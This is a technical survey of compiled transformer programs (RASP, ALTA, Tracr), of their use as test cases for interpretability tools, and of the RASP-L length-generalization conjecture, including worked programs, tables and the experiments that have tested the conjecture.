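The largest ALTA example solves SCAN, a set of tasks in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions such as JUMP JUMP. The program first parses the command into a tree, using extra input tokens as memory, and then walks through the tree to write out the actions. Its variables have more than 10^60 possible combinations of values, too many to list in a table, but the compiled model needs only 13 attention heads and fewer than 2,000 hidden units in its feed-forward step. The model is correct on the entire dataset, though the longest examples take up to 512 layers.

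### What compilation establishes

A compiled model proves that a transformer of a certain size can do the task. This gives upper bounds on the number of layers, heads, width and hidden units the task requires. The bounds may be loose, as the reduction from 14 dimensions to 6 showed, and they depend on choices the compiler made. Shaw and colleagues also compiled an interpreter for SUBLEQ, a programming language with a single instruction. It runs one instruction every three layers, while an earlier construction by Giannou and colleagues took nine. But its hidden units grow with the cube of the number of values a memory cell can hold, while those in the earlier construction grow only with the logarithm. Neither construction is smaller by both measures, so summarizing the size a task requires as a single number means deciding how to weigh layers against hidden units.

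Compilation also does not show that training would arrive at the compiled weights. In their 2025 work on description length, Shaw and colleagues used ALTA to build by hand a solution to parity that training failed to find. The model that started from the compiled weights had a description of about 870 bits and was right on every test input longer than the training examples. The model that started from random weights, with the same training objective, ended with a description of about 2.8 million bits and was right on 60.4 per cent of the longer inputs. Both models fit the training set perfectly. On SCAN, ordinary training also failed to produce a model that generalized like the ALTA program.

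Shaw and colleagues prove a limited connection between compiled weights and training. It covers only the feed-forward weights, and it assumes that training shows the network the correct output of every feed-forward step and penalizes large weights. A set of rules is minimal for some training data if removing any rule, or any condition of a rule, would change an output on those data. If the rules are minimal, the compiled weights are a local optimum, meaning that changing any one weight slightly makes the objective worse. If the rules are not minimal, the compiled weights are not a local optimum in this sense. For example, training strings with at most 20 ones never use the rule for 21 ones, so the data don't determine that rule's weights. Even when the rules are minimal, the theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches the optimum.

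### Compiled models as test cases

Compiled and trained weights look very different. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) report in *InterpBench* that most weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero, none of its variables are in superposition, and the task uses only a small part of the activations. Ordinary training on the same task spreads the weights over a wide range of values.

These regularities make compiled weights unusually easy to read. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them with Tracr, and trained a larger transformer to recover each program from its weights. In a test on 1,000 new programs, the decompiler first had to predict each symbol given the correct program up to that point. It reproduced 30 per cent of programs exactly, and 41 per cent of its outputs computed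 the same function as the original. When it wrote whole programs by itself, which is closer to real use, 26 per cent matched exactly and 73 per cent matched in function. Functional matches can exceed exact matches because different programs can compute the same function. In a sample of the training data, about 60 per cent of programs behaved identically to at least one other.

Some of the exact matches may be programs the decompiler was trained on, since about 5 per cent of the sampled programs were duplicates and Thurnherr and Riesen generated the test programs in the same way. The decompiler was also about a thousand times larger than the networks it decompiled. Thurnherr and Riesen do not expect it to work on trained weights in its current form. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* tries to decompile ordinarily trained transformers.

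Lindner and colleagues regard success on compiled models as only a minimum requirement for an interpretability tool, because a tool might succeed by exploiting the tidy weights. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) likewise recommend such models for testing methods but not for developing them. Their *TracrBench* contains 121 programs with compiled weights. They had hoped that language models would write the programs, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote 57 of the 101 in their test set (56 per cent), compared with 96 per cent when it could use Python. Its failures correlated more closely with the number of RASP operations in a program than with the number of lines.

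Gupta and colleagues tried to make the test cases realistic without losing the known answer. They trained new transformers to match both the internal computation and the outputs of compiled ones. During training, they ran a network on one input but replaced one component's activation with its value on another input. If the component had a counterpart in the compiled model, they made the same replacement there and trained the network to give the same output. If it had no counterpart, they trained the network to keep its output unchanged. Without this second requirement, components outside the intended circuit (the set of parts that carry out the computation) affected the output. InterpBench contains 86 of these networks, 85 of them based on Tracr programs, and their weights are distributed much like those of ordinary trained models.

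On these networks, ACDC, which looks for circuits by intervening on connections one at a time, clearly beat subnetwork probing, although the two had scored about the same on a handful of earlier tasks. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero, a cruder intervention than the one used in training, some components outside the known circuits affected the output. They note that these circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, though many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

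Sun and Toneva (2026) used these models in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* to test a way of telling whether two networks use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, four by sorting and two by counting, and made 100 networks from each with the InterpBench technique. Their measure compares internal representations on a scale from 0 to 1. Networks made from the same program scored high, while the average was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. All 600 networks compute nearly the same function, so the measure detects differences between programs that input–output tests would miss.

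In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents 84 InterpBench circuits and asked them what each of the 163 components does. The best agent chose the right role out of five for 79 per cent of components, and a different agent identified the overall task for 83 per cent of circuits. The agents' detailed descriptions were weaker, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1. The stronger agents usually started from sensible hypotheses but made mistakes when testing them.

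In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained one network across many known circuits to predict which connections belong to a new one. They had too few example circuits, so they retrained 30 TracrBench programs in the InterpBench manner, but only 8 passed their check. On 16 held-out cases, the network's median score was 0.946, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An existing method that they adapted to fit each case separately reached 0.950, so learning across circuits has not yet shown an advantage in accuracy.

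The known circuits have also exposed a fault in how researchers score the circuits they find. The usual measure is faithfulness, which is how well a proposed circuit preserves the model's output when researchers replace all signals from outside it. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether faithfulness favoured whichever of two equally large circuits better reproduced the full model's answers on new inputs. When the replacement signals came from other inputs, it favoured the worse of two altered circuits in 0.7 to 16.3 per cent of pairs, depending on the InterpBench task. Replacing the signals with zeros was much less reliable. On one task, this method favoured the worse circuit in 71.7 per cent of comparisons with the known one, and the circuits it favoured matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. Geng and colleagues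 attribute part of the problem to the replacement, which gives the remaining components unfamiliar inputs. When they restored selected original signals in 100 persistent cases, 96 of the wrong preferences reversed.

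## What is RASP-L, and what does the length-generalization conjecture claim?

Compiling a RASP program proves that a transformer can run it, but not that one would learn it in training. Zhou and colleagues wanted a language whose programs transformers can also learn, so they restricted RASP and called the result RASP-L, with the L for "learnable".

### Why restrict RASP?

One problem is that RASP accepts any elementwise function, however complicated, such as the remainder operation in the two-line parity program.

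The other problem is arithmetic on positions. A RASP programmer can halve the index of the last token to find the middle of the input. A transformer must compute this from its position vectors, and vectors that support halving across 20 positions may not support it across 50. The same program may therefore need different weights at each input length, which complexity theorists call a non-uniform solution. Zhou and colleagues add that transformers often fail to extend index arithmetic to longer inputs, possibly because a rule such as division by two is hard to learn for all positions from short examples.

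### The rules

RASP-L keeps RASP's basic operations but uses them under these rules:

| Rule | Reason or effect |
|---|---|
| A position reads only itself and earlier positions | This matches the causal mask of a text generator |
| Every value except an index is an 8-bit integer, from −128 to 127 | An elementwise function of one value is a table of only 256 entries |
| A program can compare indices and move an index forward or back by one | Halving an index, or adding two indices, is illegal |
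| Aggregation can return the minimum or maximum of the selected values, as well as their mean | This is the one feature that RASP lacks |
| There are no loops or branches, as in RASP | A transformer has a fixed number of layers |

The three-line program that reverses a string breaks several of these rules. It lets early positions read later ones, computes with fractions, and subtracts an index from the length.

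The index rule also separates copying prompts with unique tokens from copying prompts with repeated ones. If every token is different, a program can use one call to a library function to find the earlier occurrence of the current token and output whatever followed it. If tokens repeat, the current token may have several earlier occurrences, each followed by a different token. The natural solution is to find the matching position by subtracting the prompt's length from the current index, which RASP-L does not allow.

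RASP-L treats counts like indices, because a program could otherwise use counting to bypass the limits on indices. Counting every position so far would give the current position as an ordinary number, on which any arithmetic is legal. A program therefore can't convert a count into an ordinary integer or compare counts from two separate calls to the counting function. The parity program is illegal because it takes the remainder of a count.

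Zhou and colleagues break the rule in their program for finding the more common of two bits, which counts the 0s and the 1s in separate calls and then compares the totals. Their program for larger alphabets follows the rule because it computes the counts it compares in a single call. They acknowledge that they have not fully formalized the restrictions on indices and that there may be better ways to define them. C-RASP, the variant that researchers later used to prove theorems, allows comparisons between different counts.

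A single attention head can compute the maximum. Suppose the values are whole numbers from 1 to m. The head gives position j the score

v_j + 2m · P_ij,

where v_j is the value at position j, and P_ij is 1 if position i selects position j and 0 otherwise. For example, let m be 10, let the values be 3, 7 and 5, and let the program select the first and third. The scores are 23, 7 and 25. The third position has the highest score, so the head returns 5, the larger of the two selected values. The term 2m puts every selected position ahead of every unselected one, and v_j decides between the selected ones. The result is exact only if softmax puts all its weight on the highest score.

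This feature appears in the 2023 preprint but is not among the core operations in the version published in 2024. Omitting it changes the length of some programs. With it, sorting takes one line, because the next token is the smallest number in the context that is larger than the current one. In the published version, Zhou and colleagues build the running maximum from counts in six lines, and they no longer use sorting as a case study.

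### Counting from 1 to 4

The counting task shows how a RASP-L program generates text. The prompt is a start marker followed by the first and last numbers, here 1 and 4, and the correct output is 1, 2, 3, 4 and an end marker. Zhou and colleagues encode the start marker as −1 and the end marker as −2. In slightly simplified notation, their program is:

```
start_idx = find_last_tok(seq, START)
start_num = index_select(seq, start_idx + 1)
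end_num   = index_select(seq, start_idx + 2)
is_first  = (indices == start_idx + 2)
is_last   = (not is_first) and (seq == end_num)
next_tok  = start_num if is_first, END if is_last, otherwise seq + 1
```

The table shows the values of each variable when the whole count is in the context. Each column is a position, and `next_tok` is the program's prediction for the token after that position.

| Index | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
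|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `seq` | −1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| `start_idx` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `start_num` | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `end_num` | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| `is_first` | F | F | T | F | F | F | F |
| `is_last` | F | F | F | F | F | F | T |
| `next_tok` | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | −2 |

`start_idx` is the index of the latest start marker. To find it, the program numbers the start markers in order, and each position looks up the marker whose number equals the count of markers so far. The program needs this lookup in training because one context holds several independent examples and it must use the right one.

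`start_num` and `end_num` fetch the two numbers after the marker. Position 0 can't read position 1 without breaking causality, so `start_num` has the default value 0 there. `end_num` has the default at positions 0 and 1 for the same reason.

`is_first` is true at the end of the prompt, where the program should output the first number of the count. `is_last` is true where the current token equals the end number and the count should stop. It must exclude the end of the prompt, where the token is also the end number, or the program would stop before counting anything.

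At first only columns 0 to 2 exist. Column 2 predicts 1, the surrounding software appends it, and the program runs again with four columns. After five runs, it has produced 1, 2, 3, 4 and the end marker. The earlier columns never change, because no position reads a later one. The predictions in columns 0 and 1 are wrong, but they don't matter, because the user already supplies the tokens they are predicting.

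The program does not depend on the length of the count. However, 8-bit integers have only 256 values, so a count can contain at most 256 numbers. "Every length" is therefore an idealization for this task. The longest counts that Zhou and colleagues tested had 150 numbers.

### The three conditions

Zhou and colleagues call their proposal the RASP-Generalization Conjecture. It concerns decoder-only transformers trained "to completion", meaning until they are nearly perfect on inputs like those in training. Such a transformer is likely to length-generalize on an algorithmic task if three conditions hold:

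1. **Realizability.** A single transformer can compute the true next-token function at every input length.
2. **Simplicity.** A programmer can write this computation in RASP-L.
3. **Diversity.** The training data are varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program agrees with the task on inputs like those in training but disagrees with it on others.

Some tasks fail the first condition. The time a transformer takes for one pass grows with the square of the input length n, so no transformer, however large, can compute a next-token function that needs time proportional to n³. The condition applies to an idealized transformer. Zhou and colleagues allow infinite weights, which let attention pick out one position exactly in an input of any length.

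The second condition implies the first because any RASP-L program corresponds to a transformer that works at every length. So in practice, testing the conjecture means looking for a RASP-L program and checking that the training data are diverse.

The second condition also doesn't mention program length. Zhou and colleagues refer to a "short" program in the abstract but give no threshold. They wrote two RASP-L programs for adding two numbers, one that outputs the digits of the sum from right to left and another that outputs them from left to right. Most of the code is the same, but a block of 7 definitions in the first becomes 14 in the second. Both programs satisfy the second condition as written. Zhou and colleagues treat the difference as one of degree, and expect the longer program to be harder to learn and to need more careful training data. Without a threshold, anyone can explain a failure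 on a task with a long program by saying the program was not short enough.

It is also unclear which lines to count. The counting program has six definitions, but one of them calls `find_last_tok`, which takes five more lines in the published library. The preprint's version uses the maximum operation instead, which takes one line. Zhou and colleagues say that each line compiles into at most one transformer layer and that one layer can sometimes hold several lines, so line count is only a rough guide to network size.

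### The shortest program that fits the data

The preprint also makes a stronger claim, called the "RASP MDL principle" after minimum description length. It states that a transformer trained on a symbolic task tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training data. The transformer would then be correct on longer inputs if that program is. The published version calls the claim a toy model of "RASP learning" and adds the condition that such a program exists.

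A reader of Weiss and colleagues' paper had suggested something similar in a short post on an AI alignment research forum. The reader thought that program length in RASP might approximate the inductive bias of transformers well. Inductive bias is their tendency to learn some functions rather than others when several fit the data. The reader didn't test the idea.

A small example shows what the principle predicts when the training data are too uniform. Suppose that every training example counts exactly four numbers, with prompts such as "1, 4", "7, 10" and "20, 23". The correct program fits these examples, but so does a program that ignores the end number and stops at a fixed distance from the start marker:

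```
start_idx = find_last_tok(seq, START)
start_num = index_select(seq, start_idx + 1)
is_first  = (indices == start_idx + 2)
is_last   = (indices == start_idx + 6)
next_tok  = start_num if is_first, END if is_last, otherwise seq + 1
```

This program has five definitions instead of six, if `+ 6` counts as one step, like `+ 2` in the original. For the prompt "1, 6", it outputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and stops. For "5, 6", it outputs 5, 6, 7, 8. According to the principle, a transformer trained only on four-number counts should tend to make the same mistakes. The conjecture doesn't apply here, because the diversity condition doesn't hold.

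Adding one example of a different length rules out the shorter program, but the training data still can't rule out every wrong program. If the training counts contain 1 to 50 numbers, a program that stops either at the end number or after 50 numbers fits all of them. That program is longer than the correct one because it has an extra condition, so the principle selects the correct program. Zhou and colleagues' training results agree with this. Networks trained on counts of only one length did not generalize at all, while networks trained on every length up to 50 could count 100 numbers almost perfectly.

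The principle implies the conjecture, except when a wrong program ties with the correct one for shortest. The diversity condition rules out every shorter program that fits the training data but fails on longer inputs, so a transformer that learns the shortest fitting program should generalize. However, a wrong program of the same length as the correct one could still fit the data, and neither the principle nor the conjecture specifies which of the two the transformer would learn. The conjecture could also be true without the principle, if transformers generalize on these tasks for some other reason.

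Nobody can check the diversity condition directly for most tasks. Doing so requires showing that no shorter program fits the training data, which Zhou and colleagues expect to be intractable for much the same reason that Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. So they can't say in advance how varied the data must be, or how far beyond the training lengths a transformer will succeed.

Cheng (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, tried to make "shortest" precise by generating RASP-L programs automatically and keeping only the shortest of those that gave the same outputs on all the inputs considered. Transformers trained on the resulting tasks did not length-generalize, which Cheng takes as evidence against the conjecture. However, this procedure compares only programs that compute the same function, and the diversity condition is about programs that match on the training data and differ elsewhere.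 Cheng's training inputs were 21 to 30 symbols long, and the procedure doesn't rule out a shorter program that matches the task at those lengths but is wrong at others.

### Does the conjecture also predict failure?

Zhou and colleagues' formal conjecture gives only sufficient conditions for length generalization, so it doesn't imply that transformers will fail on tasks without a short program. Their informal statements go further. In the preprint, they write that algorithms that are simple for transformers to represent are also easy for them to learn, "and vice versa". In the published version, they use the same phrase to describe their test results, where the tasks with short programs were also the ones on which transformers generalized.

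Later papers often turn the conjecture into a two-way claim. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) restates it as saying that transformers are likely to length-generalize "exactly" on the tasks that simple RASP-L programs solve. Zhou and Nakkiran, two of the original authors, co-wrote that paper. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) uses "if and only if". *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) is more cautious. It reports the same pattern of successes and failures, but says we should not expect every task with a short program in the original RASP to be easy to learn.

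A task that has a short program and diverse training data, but on which transformers still fail, is evidence against the original conjecture, while success on a task with no short program is evidence only against the converse. Zhou and colleagues mention algorithms that transformers can represent efficiently but that are awkward to write in RASP, such as linear regression on examples given in the prompt. These algorithms are numerical, so they fall outside the symbolic tasks that the conjecture covers, but they make it doubtful that the converse holds more generally.

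The converse is also harder to test, because it requires showing that a task has no short program. Zhou and colleagues classified addition, parity and copying with repeated tokens as hard because they could not write simple programs for them. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes these as tasks with no known RASP-L program. Huang and colleagues point out that it is largely unclear how to prove that no program exists, because nobody has fully formalized RASP-L. They address this with a formal version of the conjecture.

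Another reason parity without a scratchpad is weak evidence for the converse is that the networks in Zhou and colleagues' experiments could not fit the training set. The conjecture applies only to networks that have fit their training data. This failure shows that parity is hard to learn, but it is little evidence about whether a network that had learned parity on short inputs would generalize to long ones.

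Zhou and colleagues call the conjecture phenomenological, meaning it predicts how a trained transformer will behave on longer inputs without claiming that its weights resemble those a compiler would produce. A network could therefore generalize as predicted while running a different algorithm from the RASP-L program. They consider the shortest-program principle a plausible explanation of the conjecture but leave testing it to future work. In 2026, *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* reported that transformers which length-generalize on synthetic tasks often implement simple RASP algorithms internally.

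## Do tasks with short RASP-L programs extend to longer inputs?

Zhou and colleagues first tested the conjecture on seven tasks. Transformers length-generalized on the four tasks for which the researchers had RASP-L programs of a few lines, and failed on the three for which the researchers could not write a simple program. The broadest later test, on 137 computer-generated tasks, was almost entirely negative, although many of its tasks do not meet the conjecture's conditions.

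### The seven-task experiment

Zhou and colleagues trained small decoder-only transformers from scratch, most with six layers and eight heads. Each training batch contained new random examples, with lengths spread evenly from 1 to a chosen maximum. They packed several independent examples into each context and shifted the context by a random amount, which pushes the network to treat all positions alike. They tested the network on one example at a time, without packing or shifting.

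They scored outputs by exact match, so an output counted as correct only if every symbol was right. For each setting, they trained 20 networks from different random starting weights and reported the median.

| Task | Example | Maximum training length | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 2, 5 → 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50 | Nearly perfect at 100 |
| Mode (most frequent symbol) | a b b c b a c b → b | 10 | About 50 per cent at 60 |
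| Copy, no repeated symbols | a c d b → a c d b | 40 | Perfect at 50 |
| Sort | 4, 12, 3, 7 → 3, 4, 7, 12 | 35 | Strong at 50 |
| Copy, two symbols that repeat | a b b a → a b b a | Various, below 50 | Failure at 50 |
| Addition | 48 + 37 → 85 | Various | No better than chance with 5 or more extra tokens |
| Parity | 1 0 1 1 → 1 | Various | No better than chance with 5 or more extra tokens |

Counting networks trained on lengths of 60 or more stayed nearly perfect up to 150, the longest length tested. The result at 150 rests on few cases, because the task uses only 155 numbers, which allows just six different counts of that length. The mode result is better than it looks. Guessing among the five different symbols in each string would give 20 per cent accuracy, and every mode network was perfect on inputs at least 10 symbols longer than its training examples.

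The program for mode takes three lines:

```
count    = selector_width(select(seq, seq, ==))
best     = argmax(count)
next_tok = index_select(seq, best)
```

On "abbcb", the running counts are 1, 1, 2, 1 and 3. The fifth position has the highest count, so the program outputs b. The programs for sorting and for copying without repeats are one line each. None of the four programs has to calculate a position from the length of the input.

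Addition is harder because the schoolbook method has to find where the second number starts and pair up digits by position, and both steps need index arithmetic that RASP-L forbids. The method also works from right to left, while the network writes from left to right. The sum 2,499 + 2,500 is 4,999, but 2,499 + 2,501 is 5,000, so the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digit of the question. A parity program can't take the remainder of a count, and working through the bits one at a time takes more sequential steps than a fixed number of layers can supply on long inputs. Copying with repeats also seems to need index arithmetic. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* gives programs for all three tasks in an extended language where a block of code can repeat as many times as the input requires.

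### A short program for a "hard" task

RASP-L's written rules nevertheless seem to allow a short program for copying with repeats. Suppose a start marker comes before the string and again before the copy, as in Zhou and colleagues' own copying program. Then four lines are enough:

```
part     = cumsum(seq == START)
place    = selector_width(select(part, part, ==))
match    = lasts(shift_right(place, 1), place)
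next_tok = index_select(seq, match)
```

`part` counts the start markers so far, and `place` numbers the positions within each part. `match` finds the latest earlier position with the same place number and moves one step to the right. For the string "abb":

| Index | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `seq` | START | a | b | b | END | START | a | b | b |
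| `part` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| `place` | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| `match` | – | – | – | – | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| `next_tok` | – | – | – | – | – | a | b | b | END |

The program breaks no stated rule, because it only compares counts from the same call, as the mode program does. It is also two lines shorter than the counting program, but the networks still failed on this task.

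One possible conclusion is that copying with repeats is a counterexample to the conjecture as written, unless some even shorter program fits the training strings. The other is that Zhou and colleagues meant their rules on counts to block index arithmetic, but the rules fail to do so. The second reading seems fairer to them, but it means that which tasks count as "easy" or "hard" depends partly on which programs they happened to think of.

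### What hand-picked tasks can show

Earlier work had mostly found that transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic do not generalize to longer inputs. The counting result is enough to show that the architecture itself does not prevent such generalization.

Seven tasks are much weaker evidence of how often a short program goes with success. If program length had no bearing on the outcome, four successes among seven tasks would match the four tasks with short programs once in 35 times. That would be reasonable evidence if someone had drawn the tasks at random and nobody had known the outcomes. But as Zhou and colleagues note, earlier studies had already reported strong length generalization on sorting and on a two-symbol version of mode, and addition and parity were well-known failures. For those tasks, the conjecture mainly accounts for results that were already known.

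The two copying tasks are the closest comparison because the instruction is the same in both. They still differ in both repetition and alphabet size, since the strings without repeats were drawn from 100 symbols and the strings with repeats from only two.

Huang and colleagues, whose team included two of the original authors, replicated the earlier findings on algorithmic tasks, training on lengths up to 50 and testing on lengths up to 150. But the results depend on the network's design. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the learned position vectors with rotary encodings, length generalization became worse across the tasks they retried.

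A median can also hide large differences between runs. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) used a suitable data format and position encoding to get transformers to add numbers 2.5 times as long as those in training, but success varied greatly with the random starting weights and the order of the training data.

### A test on generated tasks

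In a 2025 master's thesis, Cheng generated tasks automatically instead of picking them by hand, combining RASP-L's basic operations up to seven deep to make 1,382 tasks on strings of 0s and 1s. Cheng then took up to 30 tasks from each depth, favouring those with the most varied outputs, and trained six-layer transformers on 137 of them.

The networks were almost perfect on inputs of up to 20 bits, but on inputs of 41 to 50 bits and of 91 to 100 bits, average exact match was close to zero at every depth. They failed even on programs with only two or three nested operations, which are short by any standard, so the lack of a threshold for "short" can't explain the failures.

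The way Cheng posed the tasks is a bigger problem. A network read the whole input and then wrote an output of the same length after it. The only task at depth one returns the input unchanged. Its RASP-L program could hardly be shorter, but a network that writes its output after the input has to copy a binary string, and Zhou and colleagues' networks had failed at that task. The same difficulty affects any task in which each output symbol depends on the input bit at the same position, because the network must find that bit again.

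The conjecture is about the program for the next-token function, but Cheng's programs describe the whole output at once. Cheng acknowledges this difference and explains that the generator could not produce next-token programs. We therefore can't infer the length of the next-token program from the length of a generated one.

Many of the generated programs also appear to fall outside RASP-L. Cheng's version of `select` lets each position read later ones, and it treats indices and counts as ordinary integers, open to any arithmetic. One of the thesis's examples counts, for each position, how many positions hold a 1 when its own bit is also 1:

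```
selector_width(select(seq, seq, and))
```

For the input 1011, the output is 3, 0, 3, 3. Each 1 becomes the total number of 1s, and RASP-L forbids this use of counts. The task is also unfair as a test of length generalization. A training input of at most 30 bits can't produce a number above 30, but a random input of 91 to 100 bits usually requires a number around 48, so the network would have to write numbers that never appeared in its training outputs.

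The training data raise further doubts. Cheng gives the training lengths as 21 to 30 bits, but presents the results as if the networks were trained on inputs of up to 20 bits and tested on longer ones of 21 to 30. If the first description is correct, the networks saw a narrow band of lengths and no short examples, unlike those in the seven-task experiment. If the second is correct, they failed as soon as inputs passed the training lengths. Each task also had only 10,000 training examples. At the reported batch size and number of steps, a network went through each example about 190 times, which makes memorization easier than if it had kept seeing new examples.

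One of Cheng's further experiments, which is harder to dismiss, tested whether networks fail because they can't find the matching place in a string of repeated bits. Cheng inserted a different English word at each position as an anchor, which should make the place easier to find. After the networks were trained again, their accuracy on longer inputs did not improve. Other researchers had found that such anchors helped on a few arithmetic tasks, though those researchers fine-tuned pretrained models. Cheng concludes that something besides the matching problem must contribute to the failures.

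*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* had already suggested a reason to expect failures. A small network might find a short program by chance, but a large network with random starting weights mixes many computations together. But Cheng's networks fit their training data, so they did learn a solution, although it didn't work at other lengths.

The thesis is weak evidence against the conjecture as Zhou and colleagues state it, but better evidence against a looser version that people might infer from it, that any function with a short RASP-L program extends to longer inputs however it is presented to the network.

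### Knowing when to stop

Some failures on longer inputs occur because the network outputs the end marker at the wrong point. Exact match requires both the symbols and the stopping point to be correct, so a network that produces fifty correct symbols and then stops too early or continues too long scores zero.

Cheng's experiment with the mode task separates them. In Zhou and colleagues' format, the network outputs the most frequent symbol once. In Cheng's format, it repeats the symbol until the output is as long as the input. Cheng trained networks on both and also scored the repeated version with the correct output length supplied:

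| Output format | 1–10 bits | 41–50 bits | 91–100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One symbol | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Repeated symbol | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Repeated symbol, correct length supplied | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The networks that scored zero could still identify the most frequent symbol. They failed because they did not stop at the right point.

Supplying the length helped much less on the generated tasks. Cheng retrained the networks without an end marker and cut their outputs at the correct length, but only tasks at depth six improved. These tasks' outputs varied the least and often repeated a single symbol, so the tasks resembled the repeated version of mode. Cheng estimates that stopping alone accounts for 13 per cent of the cases and leaves the rest unexplained.

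The method comes from Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, where EOS stands for "end of sequence". They compared networks trained with an end marker and networks trained without one, and supplied the correct output length to both. On SCAN, the task of translating commands into actions, they trained on outputs up to a cutoff length and tested on longer ones. The transformers' median exact-match scores over five runs were:

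| Longest training output | With marker, network decides when to stop | With marker, length supplied | Without marker, length supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 actions | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 28 actions | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 40 actions | 0.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

A network can thus score zero even when it gets most of the content right. Training without the end marker usually helped further, even though both groups received the correct length at test time. Newman and colleagues explain that a network has to track its progress to predict the end, and that it seems to do so by absolute position, which takes unfamiliar values on longer outputs. Their direct evidence comes from the internal states of LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, so the explanation may not carry over fully to transformers. In German-to-English translation, removing the marker made no consistent difference.

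Even counting, one of the clearest successes in the seven-task experiment, shows the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues gave trained counting networks a normal prompt followed by random numbers instead of a proper count. At nearly every position, the networks added one to the previous number, regardless of the numbers before it. They also reliably started from the first number in the prompt. Their mistakes were in when they produced the end marker. Networks trained only on shorter counts sometimes failed to stop where they should, and those that generalized poorly often stopped too soon. Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures on long counts to these early stops.

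Copying can fail in the same way. Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, trained transformers to copy, flip or reverse strings of a's and b's, where flipping swaps the two letters. The encoder and decoder each had one layer and one attention head. The models trained on strings of either 21 to 30 or 31 to 40 letters. On longer strings, failure was "immediate and complete" for all three tasks.

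For copying and flipping, though, the outputs were mostly correct until the network stopped. Networks trained on only one of these tasks could often also handle strings shorter than any in training. Reversal never extended to longer or shorter strings, and even the beginnings of its long outputs were wrong. The RASP program for reversal needs two layers, so these one-layer networks could not have run it, although they solved the task almost perfectly at the training lengths.

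A further experiment shows that the end marker is not the only cause. Zavoral and colleagues padded every output with a c and a run of d's to a total of 70 symbols, so that the output always ended at the same place. On long inputs, the networks switched to the padding too early. On short inputs, they often wrote the correct letters and then cut the padding short. A network trained on results of 31 to 40 letters had only written 30 to 39 symbols of padding, but a 10-letter result needs 60. The networks had learned the usual length of each part of the output as well as the rule for producing it.

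These findings help to explain failures, but they still count as failures under the conjecture. The next-token program has to predict the end marker as well as the other symbols, so a network that stops in the wrong place has not learned the program. The conjecture does not predict success on copying and flipping, because both tasks involve strings with repeated symbols. The narrow range of training lengths also makes the study a poor test of the conjecture's diversity condition.

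### Newer systematic tests

Recent tests on larger sets of tasks have mostly used C-RASP, the more precise relative of RASP-L. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on 125 tasks that a finite automaton can solve, many of them randomly generated. They found that having a C-RASP program strongly predicted success at up to ten times the training length. The networks output the automaton's state after every input symbol, so they never had to decide when to stop. The published comparison uses the best settings and the best run for each task, so it shows whether training can succeed, not how often it does.

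Altabaa and colleagues found an exception to C-RASP's predictions. In k-hop induction, the network finds the latest earlier occurrence of the current symbol and reads the symbol after it. It does this k times, each time starting from where the last hop ended. C-RASP predicts that this is hard because C-RASP programs can only count earlier positions and cannot look up a particular one. But small transformers learned the task and extended it to longer inputs. RASP-L allows lookups, and for any fixed k a short program can compute where each position's first hop leads and then follow those links. RASP-L's looser rules therefore fit this result better than C-RASP's.

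## Does rewriting a task so that its program is shorter help?

Tasks differ in many ways, so comparing one with another can't isolate the effect of program length. Zhou and colleagues therefore also kept the task the same and changed its format. They rewrote addition and parity so that the next-token function had a short RASP-L program, rewrote mode so that it no longer had one, and trained new networks. Length generalization improved on addition and parity and got worse on mode, as expected from the change in program length.

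### Two changes to addition

An addition program has to match the digits in each column and work out the carries. In the ordinary format, matching the digits takes index arithmetic, which RASP-L forbids. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by putting a marker, called an index hint, before each digit, with the same marker for digits in the same column. For example, 54 + 37 becomes a5 b4 + a3 b7. To find the digit that goes with the 7, the program looks for the earlier b and reads the digit after it. The program for copying strings without repeats uses the same kind of lookup.

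For the carries, they reversed the answer, so that the network writes the ones digit first. With hints and leading zeros, 381 + 619 = 1000 becomes:

```
prompt:           a0 b3 c8 d1 + a0 b6 c1 d9 =
reversed answer:  d0 c0 b0 a1
forward answer:   a1 b0 c0 d0
```

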